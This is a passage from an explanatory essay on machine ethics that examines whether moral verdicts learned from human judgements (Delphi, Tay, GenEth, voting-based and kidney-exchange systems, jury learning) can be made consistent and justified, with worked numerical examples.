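Kim and colleagues think that choosing better judges won't solve the problem. In an earlier paper, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish "mimetic" systems, which imitate human values, from "anchored" ones, which tie their values to ethical principles. They and their later paper use the name "naturalistic fallacy" for deriving an "ought" from an "is". (The philosopher G. E. Moore, who coined the term in 1903, used it mainly for defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant.)

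According to Kim and colleagues, the word "values" makes the fallacy easy to miss because it can mean either what people prefer or ethical principles that someone can reasonably defend. Observing people may reveal their preferences, but not which principles are defensible. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay had learned how those users talked, but that doesn't show how anyone ought to talk.

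Kim and colleagues argue that better data may not have solved Microsoft's problem, because prejudice is often unconscious and people can discriminate without noticing, even when they believe it is wrong. An employer who believes in equal treatment may still rate a man's application above an identical one from a woman. Rawls's competent judges would try to allow for such prejudices, but they can't easily allow for ones they don't know about. Using professional ethicists wouldn't be enough either, since irrelevant factors, such as the order in which they see the cases, influence their judgements too.

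Developers need a moral standard to tell good training data from bad. Kim and colleagues argue that developers can't get this standard by applying machine learning to the same kind of data, because the argument would be circular. They conclude that developers need principles justified independently, by ethical theory. They allow that a system trained on judgements avoids the fallacy if independent principles confirm the norms it learns. In their proposal, machine learning supplies only facts about the world, and ethical principles determine what those facts imply about an action.

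The argument works against anyone who treats a verdict as right simply because it is popular. It is less effective against someone who treats a popular verdict as fallible evidence of what is right, because that person already accepts that a further premise is needed.

Kim and colleagues say that obligations can be derived from first principles instead of conflicting intuitions, but they leave the defence of their own principles to other works. Many philosophers test principles by checking whether they give believable verdicts on cases. Most of them would reject a principle that implied that torturing a cat in secret was fine. On that method, judgements about cases help to justify the principles that Kim and colleagues want to use to check those judgements. Someone who thinks that moral principles follow from the requirements of rational action alone could avoid this problem, but would have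 to defend a highly disputed theory.

### Who answers for a verdict?

Talat and colleagues would object to using a model even if its verdicts were usually right, because nobody can hold a model to account. People can ask a crowdworker to defend a judgement, but once a company has trained a model on that judgement, the worker neither controls the new verdicts nor knows about them. Responsibility for the model seems to be spread among thousands of people, none of whom holds all the views reflected in its verdicts. If the model is part of another system, such as one that screens job applicants, a rejected applicant may not know that a moral prediction played a part. European data protection law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but it is hard for them to challenge a judgement they don't know about.

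Developers and users can still be responsible. Patients can reasonably blame a hospital for choosing to follow a model's advice about kidneys. This answers the worry that nobody is responsible, if the law or the hospital's rules make clear who is. But holding the hospital responsible doesn't give patients reasons for the decision, which they may need to contest it.

Talat and colleagues also argue that people form moral views through debate and that a model can't take part in it. Delphi couldn't, since it gave only a short verdict without reasons. Current chatbots can state reasons, answer objections and change their verdicts. Talat and colleagues would probably reply that this isn't enough, because taking part in debate requires agency. They cite work arguing that language models imitate language without understanding it or meaning anything by it. Whether this is true of current systems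 is disputed. Either way, people can learn from an argument without knowing whether its author understood it, just as they can from an anonymous pamphlet.

These objections concern how people should use a model. They don't show that its verdicts are false, since an unaccountable judge may still be right. But they give a reason to prefer systems whose users can see and dispute the grounds for a decision, especially if nobody can check the verdicts directly. Talat and colleagues would rather have machines assist human decisions and engineers build in specific protections. They point out that a seat belt makes a car safer without understanding ethics.

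### What judgements could show on different views of morality

Jiang and colleagues try to avoid taking sides on what morality is. They write that if there are objective moral truths, collecting and refining judgements may lead towards them, and that if morality is a human construction, it is made from those judgements. They are right that the data could be useful on either view, but the two views would require very different additions to the data.

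Suppose 70 per cent of people in a town judge it acceptable for landlords to turn away Roma tenants, and a model predicts this perfectly.

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, the model correctly predicts what the townspeople judge, but the verdict "it's acceptable" may be false. Their judgements are evidence of what is right only to the extent that they can detect moral facts, and prejudice is a reason to doubt that they can in this case. A realist could trust the model on some questions and correct it on others, as a scientist does with a faulty instrument. However, a scientist usually has a theory of how the instrument works, while realists disagree about how people come to know moral facts and therefore about when human judgement is likely to go wrong.

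An ideal-observer theory holds that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial person would approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes related ideas from several philosophers, including Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", a standpoint from which people can assess moral rules without favouring their own aims. A model could help apply such a theory if, unlike Delphi, it learned how judgements change as people become better informed. Suppose that approval of the landlords falls from 70 per cent to 45 per cent among people who have heard the tenants' side, and to 30 per cent among those who have also lived next door to Roma families. This suggests that an ideal observer would disapprove.

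The inference would be risky because people who choose to live next door to Roma families may have been less prejudiced to begin with. To avoid this problem, researchers would need to randomly vary what people know. No real person is fully informed or impartial, so the theory always requires a guess beyond the data. Still, the theory gives researchers a reason to record what each annotator knew and whether they had a stake in the case, which a list of situations and labels leaves out.

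Relativism is the view most favourable to learning from a crowd. If an act is right or wrong only relative to a society's norms, a model that has learned those norms has learned something about what is right in that society. But a relativist must still say which society's norms count. The town contains Roma people as well as landlords, and both belong to a country whose laws may forbid discrimination. Even a relativist who accepted Delphi's American labels in the United States would be wrong to use them to judge eating with the left hand in India.

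A relativist also can't say that the majority's verdict on each question is true, because the majority verdicts in the earlier example of Anna's broken promise contradicted each other. The relativist has to identify a society's norms in some other way, for example by the principles its members appeal to when they criticise each other. If the townspeople appeal to equal treatment in every other dispute, their approval of the landlords may conflict with their own norms. A model that only predicts verdicts on single cases could easily miss such a conflict.

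Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing moral facts. On their view, if a model learned exactly which attitudes people have, there would be no further moral fact left to learn. But this doesn't make the majority right. An expressivist who calls discrimination wrong expresses her own disapproval of it, and she can disapprove of the majority's attitude as strongly as any realist can. If she learns that 70 per cent of people approve of discrimination, she still has to decide whether to approve of it herself.

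Expressivism also makes it unclear what "it's wrong" means when a model outputs it. If the model has no attitudes, it has no disapproval to express, and its output is best read as a report of other people's attitudes. Delphi's designers ask people to read its output in roughly this way. A user who takes the report as a reason to disapprove is relying on her own view that those people's attitudes should be followed.

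## Can rules and logical constraints make learned verdicts consistent?

Delphi's training never compared one verdict with another, but a rule such as "do not kill" applies to many cases at once. Researchers have therefore tried to combine rules with learned judgements. Some add rules to a trained model or learn the rules from cases people agree on. Others use principles to determine the verdict and learned models only to establish the facts. Each approach can remove some contradictions, but someone has to choose the rules, and a rule can remove a contradiction by overturning the correct verdict.

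### Correcting Delphi with more data

Delphi denied 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 statements in its human-rights test, and 0.2 per cent when the statements said what rights people "should have". The test checks whether Delphi treats like cases alike, because the versions of each right differ only in how they describe the people.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi wrongly denied about 6 per cent of the statements about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, but none of those about gender or sexual orientation. Even when the statements used "should have", it denied some about homeless people and people from North Korea.

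To reduce these errors, the designers trained a new version, Delphi+, on the original data and on corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the public demonstration. About 59,000 of the queries concerned gender, race or another social identity. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Delphi+ denied 0.7 per cent of the statements with "have" and 0.1 per cent of those with "should have".

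Jiang and colleagues regard this as approximating a top-down method, because they chose the topics to fill gaps in Delphi's knowledge. But Delphi+ contains no rule about rights. Annotators supplied the verdicts, and training still scored each case separately. A model corrected this way may learn that poor people have a right to own property without learning that everyone does.

Retraining can also make a model worse. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a model that learns all its norms from data is right only by luck, since opposite data would have led it to the opposite verdicts. Olson proposes giving such systems moral axioms, such as a prohibition on harming others, that training can't overwrite. To test for such axioms, researchers would train a system on ordinary judgements and then on the same judgements reversed. Its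 verdicts on conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, should change, but it should still condemn hitting someone with a bat. Delphi+ would presumably fail, because it could be trained to deny rights by the same method that trained it to affirm them.

Olson's test requires a line between morality and convention, and Delphi's designers cite research that denies there is a coherent one. A system that passed the test would also be unable to correct any mistake in its axioms. If a developer in 1800 had made the acceptability of slavery an axiom, no later argument or evidence could have removed it. Olson takes seriously the related objection that axioms give the people who write them more authority than the people who supply the data. Olson replies that very abstract axioms depend less on one society's outlook. That helps, but even with an abstract axiom against harm, someone must still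 decide what counts as harm and whom the axiom protects.

### How Delphi-Hybrid uses rules

Delphi's designers also built Delphi-Hybrid, which adds explicit rules to Delphi. They illustrate it with the query "mass genocide for greater good":

1. GPT-3 rewords the query, for example as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good". Filters remove rewordings that don't mean the same thing.
2. A program splits the query into its main event, "mass genocide", and a secondary one, "achieve a greater good".
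3. Delphi judges the original query, the rewordings and the parts. It rated "mass genocide" and the rewordings negative, and "achieve a greater good" positive.
4. Another model, COMET, predicts what usually surrounds such an event, such as people's intentions and how others see them. The program counts morally important terms in these predictions and applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including ones against killing, causing pain and deceiving. In this case the rules about killing and impartiality gave negative verdicts.
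5. The program marks pairs of verdicts that conflict, such as different verdicts on two wordings of the same act.
6. It chooses which verdicts to keep, and the majority of those becomes the final answer. For this query the answer was negative.

The rules allow exceptions. For example, one rule makes an act neutral if COMET's predictions suggest more strongly that the act protects life than that it kills, because saving a life may justify the killing.

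The program chooses which verdicts to keep by maximum satisfiability, a method for dealing with requirements that can't all be met. It looks for the choice that meets as many of them as possible, or those with the greatest total weight. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, let wᵢ be the weight of that verdict, and let r be the number of conflicts in which the program drops at least one of the two verdicts. The program maximises

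Σ wᵢxᵢ + r

Delphi's verdicts on the original query and its rewordings each have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from rules each have a weight of 1.

Suppose Delphi rates the original query neutral (weight 3). There are also three negative verdicts: one on a rewording (weight 3), one on "mass genocide" (weight 1) and one from the rule against killing (weight 1). Each of these conflicts with the neutral verdict. Here are three of the program's options:

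| Verdicts kept | Weight kept | Conflicts resolved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The three negative ones | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Those on the original and the rewording | 6 | 2 | 8 |

No option scores more than 8, so the scoring does not favour the consistent one. This changes if the rule about impartiality adds a negative verdict, also with a weight of 1, that conflicts with the neutral verdict. Keeping all five verdicts then scores 9. Dropping only the neutral one leaves a weight of 6 and resolves four conflicts, which gives 10, the highest score of any option.

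The method therefore doesn't guarantee consistency. If two wordings of an act got opposite verdicts and there were no other conflicts, keeping both would score 6 and dropping one would score 4, so the program would keep the contradiction. A higher reward for resolving conflicts could prevent this, but the program would then also drop more verdicts that might be correct.

It is also unclear how much the optimisation contributes. In the example with five verdicts, four are negative, so a simple vote would have given the same answer without dropping anything. Delphi-Hybrid may benefit mainly from using several verdicts where Delphi uses one. Comparing it with a simple vote on the same verdicts would separate the two effects.

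### What the rules cost Delphi

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged queries from the public demonstration, chosen because they were difficult for Delphi. They treated the majority opinion of five annotators as the correct answer. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on these queries but 2.0 points less accurate on a sample of ordinary items from the Norm Bank.

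If p is the share of difficult queries among those a system receives, Delphi-Hybrid is more accurate overall only if

3.7p > 2.0(1 − p)

This requires p to exceed about 35 per cent. Few users would ask about genocide that often, so Delphi would probably give more correct answers in ordinary use. Delphi-Hybrid might still be the better choice, because approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging a dinner guest's manners.

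The gain may also be partly a selection effect. If researchers choose queries because one system gets them wrong, almost any other system will look better on them, even if it is no better in general. A fairer test would use charged queries chosen without regard to how well Delphi handles them.

Some of the loss may come from treating correct exceptions as conflicts. Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear and on killing one to save a child are compatible. If the program treats any difference between the verdicts on a whole event and on its main part as a conflict, it becomes more likely to overturn the correct verdict about saving the child. The rule that excuses life-saving killings would help here, but many exceptions have no rule of their own.

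The program also builds a separate set of verdicts for each query. If someone asked about stealing a giraffe and then about stealing a really awesome giraffe, it would not check the second answer against the first. It would probably still answer the second query correctly, because it would judge the theft as a separate part and apply a rule about obeying the law, but this isn't guaranteed.

The designers chose Gert's principles, wrote the rules that apply them and set the weights using test results. They say that their choice is not an endorsement and that others could use different principles. Gert was trying to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use, so his principles are closer to a summary of common opinion than to an independent check on it. They don't remove the gap between what people judge and what is right. Users do have the advantage of seeing which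 rules and verdicts produced an answer, and can dispute them.

### Learning a principle from agreed cases

Rules can also come from cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. In one example, a car can take control from its driver, and five duties apply: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Ethicists score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty.

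Suppose a driver is going far above the speed limit for no apparent reason. Taking control scores −1 for autonomy and +2 for the speed limit, while leaving the driver in control scores +1 and −2. The other duties score 0 either way. Taking control is 2 worse for autonomy and 4 better for the speed limit. The ethicists judged that the car should take control.

GenEth starts with a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then sets minimum scores that rule out the wrong answers, and adds alternative conditions whenever those minimums also rule out a right answer. After six cases, its principle preferred an action that met any one of these conditions:

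- It is at least 1 better for staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 better for preventing collisions.
- It is at least 1 better for preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 better for the speed limit and no more than 1 worse for preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 worse for staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit or preventing harm.

Taking control from the reckless driver meets the fourth condition. If the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking control scores 2 lower on preventing harm, so it fails that condition, while leaving the driver in control meets the third. The principle handles an exception that a simple rule against speeding would miss, using minimum scores instead of fixed weights. Anderson and Anderson had earlier proved that adding up weighted duties can't capture how duties interact.

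GenEth also detects some contradictions in the ethicists' own verdicts. If two cases have the same scores but different verdicts, the program prompts the ethicists to distinguish them. They can do so by adding a duty or using a finer scale, or they can change a verdict instead. This enforces like treatment of like cases, but the ethicists decide which differences count. Someone who wanted to keep both of Delphi's verdicts on the giraffe could add a duty to promote awesomeness, and the program would accept it.

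The learned principle can still contradict itself on new cases. Suppose there is an object ahead, and the car can avoid it only by taking control and leaving its lane. Taking control is 2 better for preventing collisions and 2 worse for staying in lane. Taking control meets the second condition, so it is preferable to leaving the driver in control. But leaving the driver in control is 2 better for staying in lane, so it meets the first condition and is also preferable to taking control. In GenEth, "consistent" means only that the principle gives no wrong answers to the training cases. Adding this case to the training set would remove this contradiction, but others might remain.

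Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions from four areas, including driving, medication reminders and search and rescue. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. Since 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, which GenEth's principle fits by design, the result is better evidence of agreement among ethicists than of how well GenEth judges new cases.

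### Why GenEth stays within narrow domains

In the driving example, people had to choose the duties and score the actions before the program could learn anything. They would have to do this again for each new domain, because a speeding car and a lie to a friend involve largely different duties. Delphi, by contrast, could at least attempt a verdict on almost any short description.

The method also depends on agreement among ethicists. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, so GenEth gains some of its consistency by leaving out the hardest questions. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reply that a machine may have no neutral option, because doing nothing is also a choice, as when a car doesn't decide whether to brake and so keeps moving.

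Hooker and Kim also object to letting ethicists' intuitions choose the principle, because those intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. The finding that case order affects philosophers' judgements supports their objection. If ethicists' verdicts on the training cases depend on which case they see first, two panels shown the cases in different orders could teach GenEth different principles, each perfectly fitting that panel's verdicts.

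Another of Hooker and Kim's objections is less convincing. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders would each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh their gain. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of a person's autonomy should depend on how many others would profit from violating it. This is a good objection to adding up scores, but a condition in GenEth could exclude any action that is more than 1 worse for autonomy, however many people gain.

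### Using principles to test actions

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson want learned models to supply only facts, and they avoid ethicists' verdicts altogether. Their system evaluates an "action plan", meaning an action together with the reasons for it.

One of their principles is generalisation. People who act for certain reasons must be able to believe rationally that their reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons did the same. If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, a plan by agent a passes only if

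◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The part beginning with ∀x means that everyone acts this way when the reasons apply to them. The rest of the bracket means that the reasons still apply to a and that a acts on them. P means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it.

Suppose someone plans to steal a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone stole under these conditions, shops would lock up their watches and install security. Then he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test and is wrong. A survey of shop owners, or a model trained on one, could supply the prediction about security without the owners being asked whether theft is wrong.

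Describing the giraffe as "awesome" doesn't change the result. If everyone who wanted an awesome giraffe stole one when they could, zoos would guard their best giraffes more closely.

But a bad plan can sometimes pass if the reasons for it are more detailed. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and the traffic is heavy. So few drivers are ever in this situation that he could probably still get away with it if they all did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require people to state their reasons as generally as they really hold them. If the driver would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is in a hurry, and a plan based on that reason fails. The requirement is sensible, but a program can't easily find out what someone would have done in other circumstances, and Hooker and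 Kim leave this task to people for now.

The generalisation principle doesn't rule out every wrong action, so Kim and colleagues add two other principles. The autonomy principle forbids plans that one must believe would interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The utility principle requires the action with the greatest expected benefit among those that pass the other two tests.

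A plan to torture a cat because one enjoys it and nobody will see might pass the generalisation test, since people could still do it in private even if many others did. A cat presumably has no action plans in the required sense, so the autonomy principle wouldn't protect it. The utility principle would rule out the torture if the cat's suffering counted, but someone has to decide that it does. After that decision, the system would give the same verdict for "in secret" and "if others don't see it", provided it translated both phrases into the same plan.

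That translation is a weak point, because if a language model turned descriptions into plans, a change of wording could still change the plan and therefore the verdict. Factual errors can also lead to wrong verdicts, even when the logic is valid. Kim and colleagues consider a plan to use an ambulance's siren whenever it would shorten a trip. The plan fails if drivers would start ignoring sirens once every ambulance used them all the time. A model that wrongly predicted that drivers would still give way would approve the plan. If a verdict depended on three such predictions, each correct 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be correct only about 86 per cent of the time.

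The principles can also be consistent while ignoring something important. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who must brake hard to avoid a pedestrian, with another car close behind, and conclude that the driver must brake. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can believe the car behind might avoid a crash, even if that is improbable. Failing to brake doesn't pass, because the pedestrian would be hit. On this reasoning, the verdict would be the same if the vehicle behind were a full bus with a 1 per cent chance of stopping in time. Many people would think the probability and the number of passengers should matter.

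Kim and colleagues chose the three principles, and that choice has practical consequences. In a case from medical ethics, a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to tell its supervisor. Anderson and Anderson accept two biomedical ethicists' view that it should not, because telling the supervisor violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that telling the supervisor doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. They also assume that it produces more benefit, so their principles favour it. If it would lead to restrictions on the patient, those principles would require her informed consent. Each system could apply its own view with perfect consistency, and logic alone can't show which view is right.

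### Adjusting principles and judgements together

In reflective equilibrium, a person may revise either principles or judgements, and keeps the revisions. GenEth changes its principle to fit the ethicists' verdicts, while Kim and colleagues instead change their verdicts to fit their principles. Delphi-Hybrid can overrule a rule or a learned verdict for a single query, but it leaves both unchanged for the next.

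The philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun have turned reflective equilibrium into a formal model that a computer can run. The model scores a combination of judgements and principles on three measures. Account is how well the principles fit the current judgements. Systematicity is how much the principles imply relative to how many there are. Faithfulness is how far the current judgements preserve the original ones. In simplified form, the total is

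Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

where a, s and f are weights. The process alternates between two steps. It picks the principles that score best given the current judgements, then the judgements that score best given those principles, and stops when neither changes.

Suppose two people judge four lies, using invented numbers and a simple, invented scoring method. Account, the share of current judgements that a theory matches, has a weight of 0.4. Systematicity also has a weight of 0.4, and faithfulness, the share of original judgements that a person keeps, has a weight of 0.2. The two people consider three theories: lying is always wrong, it is wrong only if it harms the person deceived, and it is wrong if it harms that person or suits the liar. The first two theories contain one principle each and score 1 for systematicity. The third contains two and scores 0.5.

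| Lie | First person | Ends with | Second person | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hide a surprise party | Okay | Okay | Wrong | Wrong |
| To comfort a mother with dementia | Okay | Okay | Okay | Wrong |
| To get out of a dull dinner | Wrong | Okay | Wrong | Wrong |
| To sell a faulty car | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The theory about harm matches three of the first person's four judgements and scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. This leaves out faithfulness, which is the same for every theory at this step. The other two theories score 0.6 each, so she adopts the theory about harm. She can then keep her verdict on the dinner or change it. Counting account and faithfulness, keeping it scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, and changing it scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. She changes it, and the process stops.

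The second person's judgements best fit the theory that lying is always wrong, so by the same steps he gives up his verdict on comforting the mother. Both people end up fully consistent, with the same total score of 0.95. But they began by disagreeing about one lie and now disagree about three. Simulations of the full model can also reach different end points from different starting judgements, so reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee that people who use it will agree.

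Each person gave up one of four original judgements. If the lie about the dinner was wrong, the first person became more consistent but less accurate. She would have chosen the theory with two principles and kept all four judgements if the weights had been 0.5 for account, 0.1 for systematicity and 0.4 for faithfulness. A developer who used such a process to correct a model like Delphi would have to set these weights and supply the candidate principles, and either choice could determine which lies the model classified as acceptable.

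## Can judgements be collected and combined more reliably?

The people who supply rules and principles may be no more reliable than a crowd. Some researchers therefore still base verdicts on ordinary people's judgements but collect or combine them differently. Their proposals range from statistical models of individual voters to group discussions run by a chatbot.

### Modelling each voter

Majority voting can rank options in a circle. Suppose a car is about to crash and can choose among three outcomes. Ben ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, Carla ranks them B, C, A, and Dev ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever outcome the car chose, a majority would prefer another.

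Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, describe a system that can't produce such circles. They built it from the choices of about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. The system first learns a separate set of weights for each visitor. It represents each outcome as 23 numbers, such as how many girls, male athletes or dogs would die. A visitor's average utility μ for an outcome is the weighted sum of these numbers, and the probability that the visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z is

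P(x over z) = Φ(μₓ − μ_z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the study of models' preferences by Mazeika and colleagues. The system then averages all the visitors' weights. It does this in advance, because a car would have no time to consult a million models. When the car faces a choice, the system picks the outcome with the highest utility according to the average weights. All outcomes are then on one scale, so circles are impossible.

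Averaging weights gives strong preferences more influence than a vote would. Suppose A's utility minus B's is 1 for two visitors and −3 for a third. The average is −0.33, so the system picks B. But the first two visitors would each choose A about 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never, so a visitor picked at random would choose A 56 per cent of the time. Such conflicts seem to be rare. In tests on the Moral Machine data, the average weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

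Noothigattu and colleagues also prove two results about the averaged model. The first is that the outcome with the highest utility wins or ties under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so designers don't have to choose among those rules.

The second result concerns options that become unavailable. Under a rule called the Borda count, the last option on a voter's list gets no points and each place above it is worth one more point. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins with an average of 3 points, against 2.5 for y. If u and v become impossible, y beats x by 1.5 points to 1, although nobody has changed their mind and neither u nor v was going to win. The researchers prove that this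 can't happen when the Borda count is applied to their averaged model.

These guarantees apply only to choices between outcomes that someone has already turned into numbers. Given the same numbers, the system will always give the same answer, and wording can't affect the answer after that point. The system avoids the discursive dilemma only because it never judges linked questions. It also doesn't guarantee that like cases will be treated alike. The 23 numbers distinguish men from women and doctors from other people, so the system could consistently spare people because of their sex or job. The researchers question whether these features belong in the data.

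How well the system represents its voters is uncertain. Each visitor made about 14 choices, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when fitted to 30 choices per voter, and 92.4 per cent when fitted to 100. The researchers believe that much of the noise cancels out across voters. That is plausible for random errors, but averaging would not remove a prejudice that most visitors share.

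They don't claim that the winner is morally right. They argue that since ethicists can't agree on principles, a car may fall back on society's view after every legal rule and technical means of avoiding the crash has failed. This fallback would be more attractive if the voters were better informed. Some of the same researchers worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices correctly. These voters knew the facts far better than visitors to a website, although some of them also had a stake in where the food went.

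### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave people's judgements a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that allows the most transplants, and the researchers used moral judgements only to choose between sets that tied.

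They first asked 100 people which patient features a policy should and should not consider. Age was the most popular (80 for and 10 against), although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) followed. The researchers kept these three and dropped the rest, including whether the patient had dependants (18 to 5).

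Another 289 people then chose between patients of the eight kinds that Dickerson and colleagues later showed to language models. The researchers gave each kind a score p, chosen so that the probability of people preferring kind i to kind j is as close as possible to

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Alcoholic drinks | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
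| 30 | 1 a month | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to these scores, people will choose the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission about 66 per cent of the time (0.070 / 0.106).

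The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of patients found a match, whether or not the scores were used to break ties. But with the scores, patients of the top kind found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom kind, whereas every kind had roughly the same chance without them. Almost all of this effect fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

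The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more it matters to save that patient. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90 per cent of people would save a young patient before an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. This could matter because the algorithm adds scores together. Suppose it must choose between two patients of the second kind and a pair with one patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind. The mixed pair has the higher total, by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores, which ran from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. With these, the two patients of the second kind have the higher total, by 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, the algorithm matched each kind of patient about as often with one set of scores as with the other, so such reversals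 were either uncommon or cancelled out.

Using one set of scores removes the contradictions that arise when different people judge related cases. Dropping features that people consider irrelevant also helps the algorithm treat like cases alike. It can't directly favour patients of one race if it has no information about race, although the features it uses may be linked to race.

The priorities may still be wrong. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would want to involve patients, donors and surgeons, and to give the people making the judgements expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. This advice could correct a mistake about cancer, but it couldn't settle whether a patient should lose priority for having been a heavy drinker.

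### What the weights miss

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Many said they were weighing features against each other, though they couldn't give exact weights. Their explanations often didn't fit a weighted sum. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that one fixed weight can't represent.

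For example, one participant thought it important whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. A model that gives each dependant the same weight would count a second child as much as the first. Other participants counted dependants only if they were young, or counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the risk of dying became serious. A more complicated formula could represent any of these views, but researchers would need to know which thresholds to look for, and these varied from person to person.

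People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some participants considered past drinking because it might predict whether a patient would take care of the new kidney. Others held patients responsible for damaging their own health. Both groups might rank a heavy drinker lower, and a survey of their choices would give drinking a similar weight for each group. But if the patient had since been treated for alcoholism and no longer drank, the first group would have little reason to rank them lower, while the second might still do so. The weights would be a poor guide to this case because they don't record why drinking mattered.

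Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then decided that they might indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of some judgements. A survey would have recorded their first answers as settled, as it does for people who answer the same question differently on different days. Asking for explanations can reveal this instability, but it doesn't show that the later view is better. People may also give reasons that didn't guide their choice. And 20 interviews are too few to show how common each way of deciding is.

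### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers can also train a model to predict how opinion will divide. The model might tell the user that 60 per cent of people consider an act wrong, instead of simply calling it wrong. This is a more honest way to present a prediction of opinion, and it makes some contradictions easy to detect. If a model predicts that 55 per cent of people accept "It is okay to eat meat", it should predict that 45 per cent accept the opposite. But anyone who has to act still needs a way to turn the percentages into a decision, and always following the majority would bring back the discursive dilemma.

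A percentage also doesn't show who disagrees. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a system that predicts how each annotator would judge a new case. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes, and repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up. The researchers used it to classify online comments as toxic or not, a task on which annotators disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time.

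The table shows what a user might see for a comment that two-thirds of annotators would call toxic. The jury figures come from an example by Gordon and colleagues.

| Method | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Majority label | "Toxic" |
| Predicted split | 67 per cent would say "toxic" and 33 per cent "not toxic" |
| Jury learning | The jury's verdict is "toxic", by 8 votes to 4. The user can see each juror's predicted vote and background. Of all the juries sampled, 85 per cent reached this verdict. |

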